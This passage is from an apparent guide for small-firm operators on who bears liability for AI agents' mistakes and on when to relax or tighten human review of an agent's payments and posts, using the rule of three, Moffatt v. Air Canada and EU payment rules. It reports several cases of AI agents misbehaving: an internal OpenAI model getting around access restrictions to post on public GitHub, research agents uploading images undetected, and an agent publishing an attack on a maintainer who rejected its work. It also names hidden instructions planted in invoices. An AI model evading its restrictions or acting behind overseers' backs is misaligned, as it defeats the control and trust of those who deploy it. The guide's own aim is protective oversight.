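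The result could change if she had written "next Friday". On a Monday, some people use that phrase for the Friday of the same week and others for the Friday after. The provider could argue that its agent chose a reasonable meaning. She could reply that the agent should have asked which date she meant before buying a non-refundable ticket, and Goodwin does advise providers to pause for confirmation before higher-risk purchases.

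It could also change if she paid from a wallet that the provider runs. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a company can count as a financial institution if it holds a consumer's account, or if it issues a card or code and agrees to provide electronic transfers. The provider would then have Regulation E duties of its own. Consumers aren't liable for mistaken transfers by a financial institution's employees, so she could argue that the provider's agent should be treated like an employee. No court seems to have tested this argument.

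Lawmakers haven't decided who should pay either. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior US Treasury post, declined to take a position when a senator asked about unauthorised transfers by agents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build. That would make sense for the wrong date, since only the provider could easily have prevented the error, but less sense when the user gave a vague instruction. Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that lawyers expect the growing use of agents to lead to litigation.

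### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early decision on a company's responsibility for what its software tells customers. It comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and is the source of the facts below.

On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. He bought two flights at full price, applied within the 90 days, and didn't get the reduction. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

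Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

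The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation. A customer has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it carelessly told her something untrue or misleading, and that she lost money by reasonably relying on it. Fixing the chatbot later doesn't remove the company's liability to a customer who has already acted on the answer.

Other courts don't have to follow a small claims tribunal, and Air Canada defended itself poorly by relying on its contract terms without producing them. A company with clear terms might do better. The Canadian technology lawyer Sookman (2024), in the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of older law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and it also makes the reasoning easy to extend to newer agents, since the tribunal never asked how the chatbot worked.

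Later rulings on AI-generated statements have mostly concerned defamation, with different outcomes. In May 2025 a court in Georgia, in the US, dismissed a radio host's claim against OpenAI over a false accusation by ChatGPT. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI not to repeat a false claim that its chatbot Grok had posted on X about a campaign group's funding. An operator whose agent posts from the company's account seems closer to xAI's position than to OpenAI's, because the public sees the post as the company's statement.

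The false message about closing could be expensive for the furniture seller if a customer relied on it, for example by paying more for a table elsewhere. The owner should use the mail server's log to find everyone who got the message and send them a correction the same morning, before more of them act on the false news. If the agent had instead promised 30 customers free delivery worth $20 each, honouring the promise would cost $600, which is probably less than arguing with them would cost.

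## Deciding when to relax review and when to tighten it

An operator will want to stop reading every payment after months without trouble, and to start again after a weekend of problems. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that the agent earns its autonomy instead of getting it by default. The operator then has to decide how many correct payments demonstrate reliability.

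### How long a clean record has to be

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes ten clean approvals as a common threshold for relaxing review and shows that they are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that gets a quarter of its actions wrong still has a little over a 5% chance of getting ten in a row right. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes software that controls agents' actions, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

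If an agent gets a share *p* of its payments wrong and its errors are independent, the chance of *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 payments without an error and about 0.3% after 1,000. This is the highest error rate that is plausible given the record, and the actual rate may well be much lower. The approximation works well when *n* is above about 30.

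How low the rate has to be depends on what review costs and what it prevents. Suppose that:

- reviewing a payment costs $2 of somebody's time
- the reviewer catches 60% of wrong payments
- a wrong payment that gets through costs $400

If a reviewer catches 60% of wrong payments and each one costs the firm $400, review saves an average of $240 per wrong payment. When a review costs $2 and *p* is the share of payments that are wrong, review pays for itself if *p* × $240 is more than $2. That happens when the error rate is above 0.83%, or about one payment in 120. At exactly that rate, 1,000 unreviewed payments would lose the firm $3,333. Reviewing them would cost $2,000, and the errors the reviewer missed would cost another $1,333, for the same total.

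To be fairly sure that the error rate is below 0.83%, the firm needs about 360 clean payments, because 3/*n* must be no more than 0.0083. Reviewing them costs $720. A firm that couldn't absorb $3,333 in losses per 1,000 payments should aim for a lower error rate and a longer record.

The number of clean payments needed before dropping review rises with the cost of an error. The furniture seller gets about twelve large invoices a month. If an error on one costs $4,000 and the other figures stay the same, the seller needs 3,600 clean payments, which would take 25 years. A small firm therefore never makes enough large payments to justify exempting them from review.

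An ordinary error needn't restart the count. If every error did, an agent that gets one payment in 200 wrong, which is accurate enough to go without review, would need about 1,000 reviewed payments on average to get 360 right in a row. About 570 payments with one error support nearly the same conclusion as 360 with none.

### Where the count misleads

The calculation assumes that the firm finds out about every wrong payment during the count. If it finds out only about those its reviewer catches, it needs 600 payments with no error found, because 40% of errors go unrecorded.

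A tired reviewer makes the record much less informative. If she catches only 5% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, then finding no errors in 600 payments is compatible with a true error rate of 10%. Her review probably isn't worth $2 a payment, but the firm should replace it with a better check before it trusts the agent. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) recommends monitoring the reviewer's attention as well as the agent's correction rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals have become a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than the firm's policy allows.

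Rare, large losses seldom show up in a record of this length. Suppose one payment in 5,000 goes to a fraudster and costs the firm $50,000. The average loss is then $10 per payment, so a $2 review that catches 60% of these frauds saves $6 in losses per payment. But 93% of runs of 360 payments would contain no such fraud. The firm would need about 45,000 payments without a fraud to show that review was no longer worth its cost. Limiting the size of unreviewed payments is more practical, because the firm then relies on the record only for small ones.

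The rule of three works only for accidental errors that happen at a steady rate, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of fraud. A fraudster can send honest invoices until the firm stops checking them, and then send a false one. Any change of bank details therefore needs a phone call to confirm it, however good the agent's record is.

Payments that resemble each other also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the agent pays 30 suppliers monthly and handles each supplier's invoices the same way every time, a year's 360 payments may be closer to 30 separate tests. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 10%. Taneja and Weber also point out that a record made under review measures the agent's failure rate under review, but the operator needs to know the rate without it. She can get some evidence of that rate by letting 50 small payments go out unreviewed and checking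 them all the next morning, though even if she finds no failures, the upper bound is still 6%.

An agent that is reliable on single steps can still fail most long tasks. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time but completes only about 36% of 20-step tasks. The operator should therefore measure success on whole tasks, such as matching, paying and recording an invoice correctly.

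The record also applies only to the agent that produced it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that databases are migrated, interfaces change and tools are updated while agents are in use. The supplier may also replace the underlying model. Any of these changes restarts the count if it could affect how the agent pays. A new payee restarts the count only for payments to that payee.

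Factories have long used a similar rule. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge in which an inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction, and goes back to checking everything after finding a defect. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, also requires full inspection to resume when the product's configuration changes or production stops for more than three operating days.

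An operator can add a sampling stage between full review and no review. If she reviews one payment in ten, the average review cost falls from $2 to 20 cents per payment. But sampling is slow to detect a rise in errors. If the error rate rose to 5% at a firm making 400 payments a month, 20 payments a month would be wrong. About two of them would be in the sample, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would find about one.

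### Why a clean posting record says less

Wrong payments tend to get noticed, because a supplier complains that she wasn't paid or the bank statement doesn't match the invoices. A bad public reply may produce no complaint. For example, a customer who reads that an unsafe bookcase is safe has no reason to write in until it falls over.

Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. Suppose the furniture seller's agent has posted 360 replies without a complaint, but only one in 20 bad replies would lead to a complaint. The record is compatible with up to about one in six replies being bad. The firm would learn more if Ruth checked a random 60 of those replies against its documents.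 If she found no errors, and would have noticed any, the upper bound on the share of bad replies would be 5%.

Even a thorough check of old posts has limited value, because posts vary more than payments. Three hundred thank-you notes don't show how the agent would answer an injured child's parent. MJ Rathbun published its attack after a maintainer rejected its work, a situation that routine posts might never have tested. The operator also can't put a dependable figure on a bad post to replace the $400. A clean record can justify less review of replies that follow a fixed template, but it is poor evidence for letting the agent write freely about complaints, named people or safety.

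### When to tighten

While nothing is wrong, an operator should decide what will trigger tighter review, because an error is easy to explain away on a busy day. She can set triggers for each kind of action, using the four levels of authority described earlier.

| Trigger | What to tighten | When to relax again |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the wrong account, or a post reveals a private fact | Every action of that kind, the same day | After fixing the cause and completing a new count |
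| A second ordinary error within 360 payments | That kind of payment | After a new count |
| The model, a tool or the agent's instructions change | Whatever the change could affect | After a new count |
| A supplier changes its bank details | Payments to that supplier | After a phone call and several correct payments |
| Someone finds hidden instructions in an invoice or email | Every payment or message based on text from outsiders | After testing a fix against the same attack |
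| The approver misses too many test requests, or nobody checks the samples | Anything the agent does alone because of those checks | Once the checks are working again |

The second trigger is strict but reasonable. An agent that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong has only about a 5% chance of making two or more errors in 360 payments. An error the reviewer caught should count too, because it shows what the agent would have done without her. The warning signs described earlier, such as very short decision times, are a reason to test the approver before trusting any more of her approvals.

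EU payment law already allows lighter checks for payment companies with a record of low fraud. Under the authentication rules on EUR-Lex, a company may skip strong customer authentication for an online payment if its fraud rate for that type of payment is at or below a reference rate, the amount is under a threshold, and a real-time check finds no warning sign, such as unusual spending. The company calculates its fraud rate by value over a rolling 90 days and includes losses it later recovered.

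If the rate goes above the reference, the company must tell its regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above it, the company loses the exemption for that type and size of payment. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the reference, once it has given the regulator evidence.

Measuring fraud by value is worth copying, because one $9,000 fraud then counts for more than a hundred $40 ones. I would not copy the two-quarter wait to react, because a small firm may see one fraud in five years and should react to that one, whereas a large payment company makes enough payments for a quarterly rate to be meaningful.

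Tightening should also be easier than relaxing. In Weber and Taneja's design, software automatically reduces an agent's authority over a task when the correction rate gets too high. Restoring that authority requires both an improved record and a person's documented authorisation. The paper's small pilot scored written answers and didn't test whether agents that gained authority this way went on to behave well. Luo and Leon-Garcia apply the same asymmetry to a whole system of agents. The system may adjust its work within its limits but needs independent authorisation to widen them.

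### Returning powers one at a time

An operator who restores all of an agent's powers at once after an emergency revocation, perhaps because its work has been piling up, won't know which one to withdraw if another error follows. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a more cautious approach in a system that runs scientific computing jobs. The system's agents can read files and edit the user's own folders without asking, but they need approval for every job submission. Its developers would consider letting agents take one kind of action at a time unattended, such as resubmitting a repaired job, once they had evidence that it worked without human correction.

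For the furniture seller's agent, the sequence might be:

1. The agent reads invoices and proposes payments, but holds no credential that can send money. The owner gives it the invoice that caused the error and several variations of it.
2. It pays known suppliers with approval, and the count begins.
3. After 360 clean payments, it pays known suppliers alone up to $100. Someone reviews one payment in ten.
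4. After a further count on payments between $100 and $200, the owner raises the limit to $200. The longer record on small payments doesn't count towards this step.
5. It posts fixed replies alone, once someone has read a sample of its earlier ones. This step depends on the posting record, so it can come before or after steps 3 and 4.

New payees and changed bank details stay off the list. The owner can also give each restored power an end date, so it lapses unless she looks at the record and renews it.

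OpenAI withdrew and restored an agent's access on a larger scale in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the company had let a limited group of staff use an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post some results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model got around the restrictions on its outside access and posted them to a public GitHub project. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others in the project had already seen and used the method it described.

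After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It then built tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access, with monitoring.

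An operator can copy the order of these steps, especially replaying the failures before returning any access. The evidence that the agent was ready is harder to judge. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't necessarily attempt the same unwanted action in every replay, so a replay without it may be luck. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, but without a count of sessions, nobody can calculate an upper bound on how often it happens. Incidents could also have gone unnoticed, as happened when OpenAI's research agents uploaded 53 images without its knowledge.

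### Pressures against tightening

The benefit of less review is easy to measure, because every skipped approval saves somebody's time that day. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) tested a simulated agent on purchasing records. As the researchers let the agent handle more uncertain steps without help, people stepped in less often, but the agent and its human helpers completed fewer cases safely.

| Human interventions per case | Cases completed safely |
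|---|---|
| 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 1.90 | 45.2% |

Between the first row and the last, interventions fell by 37%. If each intervention costs $2, the firm saves $224 per 100 cases, but about ten more of those cases go wrong. The firm therefore saves money overall only if an unsafe case costs less than about $22. Safe completion fell by about 8 percentage points for each intervention saved per case in the first reduction, and by about 12 in the second. These figures come from one simulation, so another firm's agent could do better or worse.

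Vendors also push toward less review through their defaults, such as Claude Code's auto mode, because customers dislike interruptions. OpenAI has been tuning its new safeguards to interrupt less, and says this has not weakened them. An operator should compare her settings before and after every update, and treat a changed default as a change to the agent.

Staff cuts make tightening review slow even when everyone agrees it is needed. In the worked example, reviewing 400 payments a month costs $800, far less than a clerk's salary, so the firm may cut the post once the agent's record looks good. But the clerk also knew the suppliers and could have taken over the payments in an emergency. Before cutting the post, the firm should decide who would review payments if it had to restore approval the next day. That person should review every payment for one day each quarter to stay in practice.

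Competition makes it harder to tighten review of some actions than others. A shop that answers customers in a minute may take business from one that answers the next morning, but few customers know or care how quickly a shop pays its timber supplier. A firm can therefore tighten review of payments with little effect on its ability to compete. Where speed wins customers, a firm that tightens review alone may lose them to a rival that takes more risk. The EU's fraud thresholds reduce this problem among payment companies, since every company that exceeds the reference rate for two quarters loses the same exemption.

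Taneja and Weber warn that operators tend to switch off a control that interrupts them at every significant action, which is also a reason not to tighten review too readily. After an error, adding one rule that catches it and sending a reviewer the 15 payments that most resemble it may therefore do more good than having her review all 400 payments again.
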